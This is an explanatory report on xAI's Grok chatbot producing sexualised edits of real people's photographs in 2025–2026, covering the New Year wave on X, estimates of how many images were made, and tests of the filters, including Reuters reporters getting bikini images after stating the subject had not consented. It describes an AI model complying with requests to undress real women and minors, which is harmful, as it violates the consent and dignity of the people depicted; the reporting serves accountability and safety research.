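# Grok's image tools and the non-consensual sexualised images of real people, 2025–2026

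## What did Grok's image tools do to pictures of real people?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company. xAI released it in November 2023 and offers it through its own app and website and inside X (formerly Twitter), which Musk also controls. Grok has produced pictures as well as text since August 2024. During 2025, some users found that it would edit a photograph of a real person, usually a woman, to remove most of her clothes. Around New Year 2026, so many people on X were publicly doing this to photographs of strangers that several governments opened investigations.

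X and xAI became sister companies under one holding company in March 2025. When the New Year images appeared, xAI was still separate from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In February 2026 SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The purchase included X. In July xAI took the name SpaceXAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026).

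Undressing, or nudification, means using AI to alter a picture of a clothed person so that they appear naked or nearly naked. A non-consensual intimate image is a real or fabricated nude or sexual image of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. Laws differ on whether near-nudity counts, which matters for Grok because many of the pictures it posted on X showed people in swimwear or underwear rather than naked. In many legal systems, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes AI-generated images. Press reports use "deepfake" loosely to mean a realistic synthetic picture or video, most often of a real person.

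### Three routes to an image

Users could get a picture from Grok in several ways, which differed in who would see the result. The clearest account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law.

**Public replies.** Grok has its own account on X, @Grok. When someone tags it under a post and types a request, it replies in the same thread, visible to anyone who can read the thread. xAI enabled the account to generate images in March 2025 and to edit existing ones about a month later.

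In late December 2025, X added an "Edit image" button to the pictures in users' posts. Users could click it to open Grok's editor, even on other people's posts.

**Standalone Grok.** The separate app and website hold Grok Imagine, the image and video generator. Other people can see what a user makes there only if the user shares a link or posts the file somewhere. (X also has a private Grok chat window that works the same way.)

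Grok Imagine is also the name of the underlying model. According to the Privacy Commissioner, xAI began using it for all of Grok's image functions in July 2025, and it preserved faces from source photographs better than its predecessor did. The same improvement that helps with family portraits also makes fake nudes more convincing.

### "Remove her clothes", May 2025

Within weeks of Grok's public replies gaining an editing function, users were using it to sexualise photographs of women. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, noticed the practice, and *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported it on the technology site 404 Media on 6 May 2025. Users replied to women's photographs with "remove her clothes", and Grok answered in the thread with a version showing the woman in a bikini or lingerie. Sometimes the reply held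 only a link to a separate Grok chat, where the image would appear.

Requests for complete nudity failed. In one exchange, Grok had already reduced a woman's outfit to her underwear, and when the user asked it to go further, it refused, citing privacy and consent. Some kind of filter therefore blocked nudity but allowed underwear, though the woman had consented to neither. Maiberg pointed out that dedicated "nudify" apps are worse in the sense that they produce full nudes, but considered Grok particularly bad because it was so easy to reach and often put the fake directly beneath the woman's own post.

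The practice was still small when Newcombe's Gizmodo article, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, reported that dozens of users appeared to be making such requests and that the habit seemed to have caught on first in Kenya. When the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme asked Grok to explain itself, it replied that there was "a gap in our safeguards" and promised a policy review. Journalists quoted this reply widely, but it was chatbot output, and X itself had not commented when the articles appeared. After the 404 Media report, Grok started to answer these requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. The reason for the change is unclear, and by the end of the year very similar requests were working again.

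### The Taylor Swift video, August 2025

xAI released Grok Imagine to the public in the standalone app on 4 August 2025. It makes still pictures from a written description and then turns a still into a short video, using one of four presets: Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy. xAI planned for it to produce nudity. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025) quotes a since-deleted post in which an xAI employee, Mati Roy, advertised "a spicy mode that can do nudity". Nobody outside the company knew at the time whether it would make nude images of real people.

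Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, found out on her first try, which she recounts in The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). She went through these steps:

1. She typed "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys", a request with nothing sexual in it. (Coachella is a music festival.)
2. Grok returned more than 30 stills. Several already showed Swift in revealing clothes.
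3. Weatherbed opened one in which Swift wore a silver skirt and a halter top.
4. She tapped "make video" and chose "spicy" from the menu.
5. The app asked her to confirm her year of birth, and she did.
6. In the resulting clip Swift tore off her clothes and danced in a thong before a crowd.

Weatherbed had not asked for nudity. She had picked the "spicy" preset, so a sexual tone was to be expected, but the app gave no warning that the preset might strip a named woman to the waist.

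The same test also showed some limits. When Weatherbed asked the still-image generator outright for nude pictures, of Swift or of people in general, she got blank squares. It did make photorealistic pictures of children, and the spicy option could still be selected for them, but in all her attempts the video only added ordinary movement. Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025) adds that Grok also seemed to reject requests to make Swift look overweight. The blocks therefore applied mainly to what users typed, and the spicy preset, which required no typing, still produced nudity.

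The age check appeared once and required no proof. The Consumer Federation of America found that the phone app pre-filled the year of birth as 2000, so the default age was an adult's. The website offered two buttons and highlighted the one for adults.

One tester's results with one celebrity show that the failure was possible and needed no skill, since an ordinary user following the menus produced it immediately. Weatherbed's article gives no failure rate. In "several" of the other clips Swift ripped off most of her clothes, while in some she only swayed or gestured suggestively towards them, but Weatherbed does not say how many clips there were in total. Swift is also an unusual subject, because the model was presumably trained on a great many photographs of her, and even so Weatherbed found the likeness recognisable but imperfect. Typing the name of someone who isn't famous would probably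 not have produced that person's face.

Other outlets soon tried the tool, and Ticong (2025) collected their results in *From Taylor to Scarlett*. Deadline asked for "Scarlett Johansson walks the red carpet" and got the actress lifting her dress to show her underwear, although the app sometimes blocked the result. Gizmodo compared clips of women and men. The women were often topless or fully nude, and Gizmodo got revealing or nude versions of Melania Trump and Martha Washington, while Musk, Jeff Bezos and Barack Obama kept most of their clothes on. Men stayed more clothed even when the prompts were identical; the actor Timothée Chalamet, for example, only took off his shirt.

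Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has worked on legislation against pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC that this was "not misogyny by accident, it is by design", as quoted by Firstpost. The tests don't quite show that it was deliberate. They agree on the direction of the difference, and Gizmodo's identical prompts rule out the wording as its cause. But a model trained on an internet full of sexualised pictures of women might behave this way without anyone at xAI intending it, though xAI still decided to release it in that state. The difference was not permanent. After xAI tightened its rules in 2026, a male reporter at The Verge found that Grok readily undressed him in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

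The Consumer Federation of America tested the app on 11 August, four days after xAI made it free to everyone, and found that the spicy preset worked only on pictures Grok had generated, not on real photographs that users uploaded. The group warned that removing this limit would be "a small moderation choice" which xAI could make at any moment. While the limit lasted, the people most exposed to spicy mode were those famous enough for Grok to generate their likeness without an uploaded photograph.

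### One-click editing and the New Year wave

On 23 and 24 December 2025 X rolled out the "Edit image" button. Musk promoted it on Christmas Day with a clip of a user adding two children to a photograph of a couple. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), a user on a computer held the cursor over any picture on X, clicked the icon that appeared, typed the change they wanted and had the new version in seconds. The person who had posted the picture received no notice and could not opt out. Artists were the first to object, and some said they would stop posting on X. The only workaround users could suggest was to upload pictures as GIFs, on which the button did not appear, but this reduced their quality.

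According to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025), X's phone app had already let users edit strangers' pictures since at least April, from a menu that opened when they pressed and held an image. Few people would have found it there. The button made the feature easy to see. Editing required only a photograph, so it worked as well on a photo of a private person on holiday as on one of a pop star.

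Accounts differ on where the edited pictures went. PiunikaWeb (2025) wrote at the launch that the edits "get posted as replies". The Privacy Commissioner, who had written submissions from both companies, says that the button sent users to the Grok website, where they could download the result or choose to post it on X. The Commissioner's version is probably more reliable. It means that the fakes under women's posts came mainly from the @Grok account, which automatically published its edits in the thread, rather than from the button.

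The button and the wave of images still appeared at the same time. In *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, a report for Deutsche Welle, Fatimah (2026) dates the flood of complaints from the button's release. X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that they began investigating on 28 December. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls.

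On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), dates the surge in interest to those posts. In the nine days that began on 31 December, @Grok posted about fourteen times as many images of all kinds as in the nine days before. The button had already been live for most of the earlier period, which is evidence against the idea that it set off the wave alone. But the trend was also spreading before Musk posted, so the timing cannot show how much of the rise he caused. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) reports that the trend started with pictures of famous figures. Musk's request was a joke about himself, but other users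 requested such pictures of women they had never met.

The requests were mostly short and blunt. Dazed quotes "put her in a string bikini" and "turn her around and cover her in glue", typed under photographs that mainly young women had posted. Conger and colleagues found images of women drenched in fluids or holding sex toys. X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards by using harmless-sounding words. Some users surely did, but plain requests for a string bikini also worked.

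The targets included influencers, musicians, actresses and people who appeared to be everyday users of X. Men and children were also among them. Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that targets ranged from OnlyFans performers to a deputy prime minister. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women* reviewed 500 Grok images and found that about 5 per cent targeted women through religious or traditional clothing, such as hijabs and saris.

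Standalone Grok was producing more explicit material, mostly out of public view. *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X*, another WIRED article from January 2026, drew on about 800 archived images and videos made with Grok Imagine, which Paul Bouchaud of the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics had reviewed. Two of the videos showed a naked likeness of Diana, Princess of Wales, having sex. The sample came from links that people had shared and others had archived, so it doesn't show what a typical user made, but it does show that the app could produce much more explicit material than the bikini images on X.

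Fake nudes and the harassment of women on X were already old problems, as 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) argues. Sexualised deepfakes of Taylor Swift had flooded the site in 2024, before Grok could make images. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, told the New York Times that earlier nudifying tools had never been as easy to use as Grok or had a large social network built around them. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs* drew a similar contrast with August, when the product was a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use real photographs. Now an account that xAI ran was publishing the images. On 8 January X limited the account's image-making to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply.

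### What people said it did to them

Cress reported in *Woman felt 'dehumanised' after Musk's Grok AI used to digitally remove her* that Samantha Smith, a freelance journalist, told the BBC she felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype" after users had Grok digitally remove her clothes. Smith knew that the body in the pictures was not hers, but she said "it looked like me and it felt like me", and that it was as violating as if someone had posted a real nude of her. When she wrote about this on X, other users asked Grok for more pictures of her, according to *Woman felt 'dehumanised' after Elon Musk's AI Grok was used to remove*.

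Julie Yukari posted a New Year's Eve photograph of herself in a red dress with her cat. Olson (2026) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *Elon Musk AI’s Fake Nudes Are a Provocation Too Far*, that users tagged Grok and asked it to undress her, and that AI-generated nudes of her were circulating on the site within hours. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said that users had also made sexualised fakes from her photographs, including one taken when she was a child. She regarded the fakes as a form of revenge porn and later sued xAI.

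Other women argued with the account directly. On 5 January, one of them wrote "Immediately delete this" and "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised picture of herself, in a post that Conger and colleagues quote.

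## How many images were made, and how reliable are the counts?

The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X around New Year 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) put the total at about 3.0 million, including images of men and children. Neither figure came from X or xAI. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked the companies for a breakdown, X said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI said it had no reliable way to produce one for standalone Grok. Outsiders had to rely on the images that the @Grok account posted publicly and the requests that users typed to it.

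CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million, used an AI model to sort them and scaled the result up. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's table of results. Conger and colleagues at the Times took their total from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, then checked a selection by eye.

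Several smaller counts had come out during the wave. Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, followed Grok's account for 24 hours, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives the hourly rate. Bouchaud (2026) classified 20,000 images for the nonprofit AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) counts requests rather than images, as does *Grok’d*, by the research group Centre for Information Resilience (CIR). The firm Peryton Intelligence also counted requests.

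| Who counted | Period | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 29 December–8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million posted images | 12,995 sexualised, scaled up to about 3.0 million, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children |
| New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | 31 December–8 January | 525,000 of 4.4 million posted images | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
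| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Images posted by @Grok | About 6,700 an hour "sexually suggestive or nudifying" |
| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 posted images | 53% with people in minimal attire; 2% with people who appeared 18 or younger |
| Reuters | Ten minutes, 2 January | Public requests to put people in bikinis | 102 requests |
| Peryton Intelligence | Peak day, 2 January | Requests to Grok | 199,612 requests |
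| CIR | One hour, 7 January | Image requests found by keyword | 1,641 requests |

Requests are a poor guide to the number of pictures, because Grok refused some of them and researchers find only those that match their search. Reuters and Peryton both cover 2 January. If requests had continued all day at the rate Reuters saw, there would have been about 14,700, roughly a fourteenth of Peryton's number. Reuters searched only for bikini requests and said it could not determine the full scale. CIR searched by keyword because X restricts access to its data, so its finding that 98 per cent of requests about women were sexualised applies only to the posts that matched its keywords.

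Oh's hourly figure counts images, but it is hard to reconcile with the larger studies. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* adds that Oh judged 85 per cent of Grok's images to be sexualised, which implies about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour. The Times' total averages about 20,000 an hour over nine days. Either the traffic had fallen considerably by 5 January or Oh's collection missed many posts.

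### CCDH's arithmetic

In CCDH's sample, 12,995 of 20,000 images met its definition of sexualised, which is just under 65 per cent. Since the full set held about 4.62 million images, each sampled image stands for about 231 posted ones:

- 12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images
- 101 × 231 ≈ 23,300 sexualised images that appeared to show children

A random sample differs slightly from the whole by chance. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* images, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95 per cent of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 20,000, the margin is ±0.66 percentage points, or about 31,000 images. Allowing for sampling error alone, the total is therefore between about 2.97 and 3.03 million.

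CCDH's estimate for children, 23,338 images, is less certain than its total because it is based on only 101 pictures in the sample. The same formula gives a margin of about 20 pictures either way. Each picture represents 231, so the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The margin of error is nearly a fifth of the estimate, compared with 1 per cent for the total.

Reports disagree about the dates the estimate covers. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* and Conger and colleagues both give 29 December to 8 January, which is eleven days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 9 January as the end date, which would make it twelve. Only eleven days is consistent with CCDH's reported rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, because 3,002,712 images works out to 190 a minute over eleven days and 174 over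 twelve.

### What the AI model counted

Sorting the images could have introduced much larger errors than sampling them did. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), CCDH used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each image was photorealistic or sexualised, and how old the people in it looked. The model had an F1 score of 95 per cent. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged images that were correctly flagged) with recall (the share of images that should have been flagged that the model did flag).

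With an F1 score of 95 per cent, the classifier's errors alone could put the total off by about 10 per cent, or 300,000 images, in either direction. That is ten times the sampling error. If every error was a wrong flag, only about 90 per cent of the flagged images belonged in the count, and the true total would be about 2.7 million. If every error was a miss, it would be about 3.3 million. The truth is probably nearer the middle, since wrong flags and misses would cancel out if they were equally common. These figures assume that the model did as well on the sample as it had in the check.

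In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson calls the sample "manually reviewed". But the results table describes the analysis as AI-assisted, and Red Hot Cyber mentions manual checks only for the pictures of children, so it seems unlikely that anyone looked through all 20,000 images.

The count also depends on how a sexualised image was defined. According to the definition quoted by Engadget, a photorealistic image counted if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or if it depicted sexual fluids. Some of the pictures that met this test were degrading, such as those of women wearing only dental floss or transparent tape. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would also have met it, as would an ordinary beach scene. The definition is reasonable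 for a study of undressing, because users so often asked for bikinis, but it doesn't support Red Hot Cyber's description of all three million images as "sexually explicit".

Age is harder to judge than clothing, particularly in a picture that an AI has altered. CCDH staff checked every image that the model had marked as showing a child, to confirm that the person was clearly a minor. This guards against counting adults as children, but it would miss teenagers the model had classified as adults, because those images would not have reached staff. Errors in judging age are therefore more likely to have made the count of 101 too low than too high. CCDH left cartoons out of its main figures and estimated separately that Grok had made about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children.

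Google's Gemini model classified 2 per cent of Bouchaud's 20,000 images, about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. That group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) later added that the people in it were "not necessarily in minimal attire". Bouchaud checked the group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. Those 30 images were 0.15 per cent of the sample, while CCDH's 101 were 0.5 per cent of its own. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but Bouchaud's period ended just as the surge began, and CCDH's definition covers poses and fluids as well as clothing. Bouchaud collected the images without a content filter but did not describe them as a random sample. The model's results on clothing and gender were checked against only 100 images, enough to catch a large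 error but not one of a few percentage points.

### Why 41 per cent and 65 per cent can both be right

The Times and CCDH covered nearly the same set of images. Their totals were close, at 4.4 million over nine days for the Times and 4.6 million over eleven for CCDH, whose two extra days came before the steepest part of the surge. They differed in what they counted.

Part of the gap between the Times and CCDH estimates arises because the Times counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81 per cent of the people in minimal attire. If the same was true of CCDH's sexualised images, about 53 per cent of everything Grok posted would have been sexualised images of women, which would close half the gap. The remaining twelve points or so probably come from the Times using a stricter test. Conger and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and their article links to OpenAI's moderation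 tool, which is built to detect sexual content. Such a tool would presumably not flag many of the plain swimwear pictures that CCDH's definition automatically includes.

The Times calculated the share from 525,000 images, all dated 1 to 7 January, but applied it to all nine days. The article doesn't describe the images as a random selection. Sampling error is negligible with so many images, but the total would be off if the share was different on 31 December or 8 January.

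CCDH is a campaign group, and Musk sued it in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The Times' separate analysis gave a lower figure, but it still makes the scale hard to dismiss as a campaigner's exaggeration. For women alone, 1.8 million is the safer number to quote. Three million is a fair estimate for the broader category, as long as it is quoted with the definition.

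### Consent

CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, and it did not determine whether anyone had consented. Its total does not separate edited photographs of real women from pictures of invented women made from written descriptions, or from pictures that people requested of themselves. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) noted on the day of the report's publication that the report gave no number for images made without consent.

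Many later accounts dropped this qualification and so overstated the study's finding. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, gave the estimate as "around 3 million non-consensual sexualized images". The Privacy Commissioner restated it as three million "sexualized deepfakes".

The non-consensual share was still probably large. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and found that 95 per cent were replies to other posts. In 97.5 per cent of those replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the post they were replying to. Many of these users only wanted a question answered, but at least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. A PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected and analysed roughly 500 posts, and the Guardian reported that nearly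 three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. A few hundred requests can't represent everything that Grok posted, so this share can't be applied to the figure of three million.

The number of victims is also unknown. Several users could request edits of the same photograph, and one user could request edits of many. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from requests by about 8,500 users, but nobody has counted the people shown. Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6 per cent of the images, so most of the rest probably showed private individuals or minor influencers.

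### What the public counts miss

All the totals cover only images posted by the @Grok account on X. They exclude pictures from standalone Grok or X's private chat window unless @Grok also posted them. Bouchaud reviewed about 800 items from the app for *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X*, but these came from a cache of only around 1,200 links, too few and too unusual to support an estimate of the app's output. AI Forensics also reviewed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Users had probably shared these conversations, in which case they would not be typical either.

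Some of the worst material may have circulated outside X. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, reports in *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) that it found sexual images of girls on a dark web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. The attribution to Grok relies on those users' claims. Counts of posts on X would not have included these images.

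Deletion also affects what researchers can find. Of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still publicly accessible in posts on 15 January, so anyone who started collecting that day would have missed most of them. Engadget adds that the image files could still be opened at their direct addresses after the posts were gone.

Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people until it closed in 2025. Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego found that at its peak in 2023 the forum hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people. The Times' figure for Grok, 1.8 million images posted in nine days, is about forty times as many items. But the forum's items were sexual videos of real people, while Grok's were still images. Many of those showed women in swimwear, and an unknown number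 showed women who don't exist. Oh's analysis, which compared X with other websites on undressing specifically, also found that X had become one of the top sites by the first week of January.

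## What safeguards did Grok have, and did xAI's changes work?

Grok had rules and filters against sexual images of real people well before January 2026, but they allowed much of what users were asking for. After a surge of these images around New Year, X and xAI restricted the public @Grok account, and the surge there subsided. But journalists could still use the standalone app and website to digitally undress real people weeks after the companies had announced a fix, and xAI has not shown how often its newer filters fail.

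### Rules and filters before the wave

xAI's Acceptable Use Policy already prohibited sexualising children and depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". A bikini edit is not obviously pornographic, so the second rule did not clearly cover many of the pictures on X. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it also filtered what users typed and what the model produced, partly by checking for key words such as "child". In addition, it used lists of hashes, digital fingerprints that identify known child abuse images.

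A keyword check misses requests phrased in other words. A hash list catches only pictures that someone has already catalogued, so it misses an image that Grok has just edited. X's own moderation filters had the same weakness, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based largely on interviews with former employees.

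xAI had considered the danger. In a privacy assessment it noted that someone could use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, given its safeguards. It did not assess the @Grok account separately, because it regarded the account as just another way to reach the same functions. The Commissioner disagreed, since @Grok's pictures are public.

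The AI safety team at xAI had two or three people for most of 2025, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. But the xAI team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so this isn't a count of everyone who worked on image filters or moderation. X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. In early December, a few weeks before the "Edit image" button appeared, three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

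xAI had also become more permissive about training. It originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. By summer 2025 that had changed. One person who worked with the image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of them. That is one person's recollection, but it fits what outsiders had seen on X in May.

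The biggest AI companies have typically set strict limits on making or editing pictures of people, to prevent child abuse material and fakes of celebrities. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley professor who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that companies were now loosening such guardrails as they tried to show growth. xAI deliberately set looser rules. Musk said that with adult settings switched on in the United States, Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film. This makes filtering harder, because xAI has to determine whether the person in each picture is real, which a company that blocks all nudity does not need to do.

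### The January paywall

The first restriction visible to users came on 8 or 9 January, when the @Grok account stopped making images for people without a paid X subscription. The account said image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers" (Fortune, 2026). Free users could still reach the same tools through the "Edit image" button and standalone Grok, and subscribers could still ask for images in public.

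X argued that it could hold paying users accountable if they abused the tool. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Fortune that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. He also pointed out that offenders are identified only after the image exists, which does nothing to limit what the model can generate.

xAI told the Commissioner that it made a second change on 8 January, blocking @Grok from answering prompts for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, a running timeline for the news site Futurism, wrote that paying users could still undress people on 9 January. But some filtering had probably begun by the middle of the month. AI Forensics had found people in minimal attire in more than half of its sample from the week after Christmas, and by 13–14 January the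 share was close to 10 per cent. A paywall reduces the number of images, but there is no obvious reason why it should reduce the share that are revealing by so much. The fad may also have been fading.

### The block announced on 14 January

Late on 14 January, X's safety team announced two further measures. The first was a block on editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It applied to all users worldwide, including subscribers, but the announcement mentioned only "the Grok account", meaning the public replies. The second was a geoblock. X and xAI would stop users in places where such images were illegal from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear. This also covered the standalone app, but the companies did not say which places these were.

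xAI later described the change more broadly. It told the Commissioner that from 14 January the same preventive measures applied to standalone Grok and to the private chat window on X, for all users. Tests over the next two weeks show that, if so, they often failed.

*Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Associated Press, 2026) confirmed that, the morning after the announcement, free users could still open the editor through the "Edit image" button and on the standalone app and website. A free account in California also produced images of people in bikinis, though the geoblock might not have applied there. According to Dupré's summary of reports by WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge, the app and website were still producing photorealistic nudes of real people on 15 January, including for users in the UK. The UK results are harder to explain, because the government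 there was about to bring into force a law against making such images.

On 26 January, CBS News reported in *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* that the tool still worked for verified X users in the UK, the United States and the European Union, as well as in the standalone app.

AI Forensics also reviewed 2,000 Grok conversations, most of them sexual, after the announcement. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported for Euronews that the group did the analysis on 19 January and found that users could avoid the restrictions by using Grok's website or Grok Imagine. Some of the conversations may predate the restrictions, so the sample is weaker evidence than a direct test that Grok was still making such images. When Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image the day after the analysis, it refused and said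 that users "cannot reliably generate naked or half-naked images" with it, but CBS News managed to use it to undress people in images less than a week later.

### What happened when Reuters told Grok there was no consent

The most systematic published test is Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and made up stories in which the person in the photograph was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the counts:

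| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. One reporter asked for a picture of a friend's sister in a purple bikini and added, "I didn't ask her permission to do this", and Grok made it. Another said that a shy colleague had been abused as a child and definitely did not consent, and Grok produced two images of the man in a small bikini.

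Grok produced the requested images less often in the second round, but that may not mean the filters had improved. With so few requests, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything, and often could not tell why a request had failed. Sometimes Grok gave no answer or an error message, and sometimes it drew a different, apparently invented person. It replied that the request was inappropriate only seven times.

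The test showed that telling Grok about the lack of consent did not reliably stop it. Reuters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, so a general-purpose chatbot can be made to refuse these requests. The reporters chose their own prompts, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users succeeded. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images on the same scale.

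After the January changes, a male reporter for The Verge found that Grok would readily undress him in images made in the app, on X and on the website. Engadget concluded that the changes stopped some of the more obvious requests but that users could get round them with creative prompting.

### The March paywall and the images still online

By 19 March, xAI had closed the Imagine section of standalone Grok to free users, but it told the Commissioner that they could still make images in the app's ordinary chat, up to a limit. Paying users could still use both, so only the filters limited what they could make.

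In April, NBC News found "dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos", as quoted by NCOSE (2026), an American campaign group against sexual exploitation. X's safety team responded that it prohibited users from making explicit deepfakes without consent and from using its tools to undress real people.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED looked again in June, checking hundreds of public links to Grok's website, and found dozens of sexualised images and videos made without consent, some of them photorealistic. The people shown included celebrities and the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. After WIRED contacted the companies, the material disappeared from the site and X took down the posts that linked to it.

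WIRED's finds show that xAI was still hosting deepfake nudes five months after its January promises. Social Media Today took them as proof that Grok was still generating such images too. That may well be true, but the website hid the dates on which users had made the images. Some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier, but the images themselves could have been older. xAI had told the Commissioner that it was proactively checking social media for offending content, but it had evidently missed links posted on X itself.

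Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that fewer such images were appearing on X. Users of Reddit and deepfake forums, who had no reason to favour xAI, were complaining about the tighter moderation. But Ajder still considered Grok's safeguards worse than those of other mainstream tools. WIRED found that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked the kind of prompts used to make the images, although Gemini accepted one and rejected another. This seems to be the latest outside test of any size, so the state of the filters in late 2026 is uncertain.

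### What evidence did the companies supply?

X told the Commissioner in March 2026 that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not say how many violations there had been before, so the number remaining is unknown. Half of the totals that outsiders estimated for the New Year wave would still be enormous. xAI supplied no figures on how well the changes had worked in standalone Grok.

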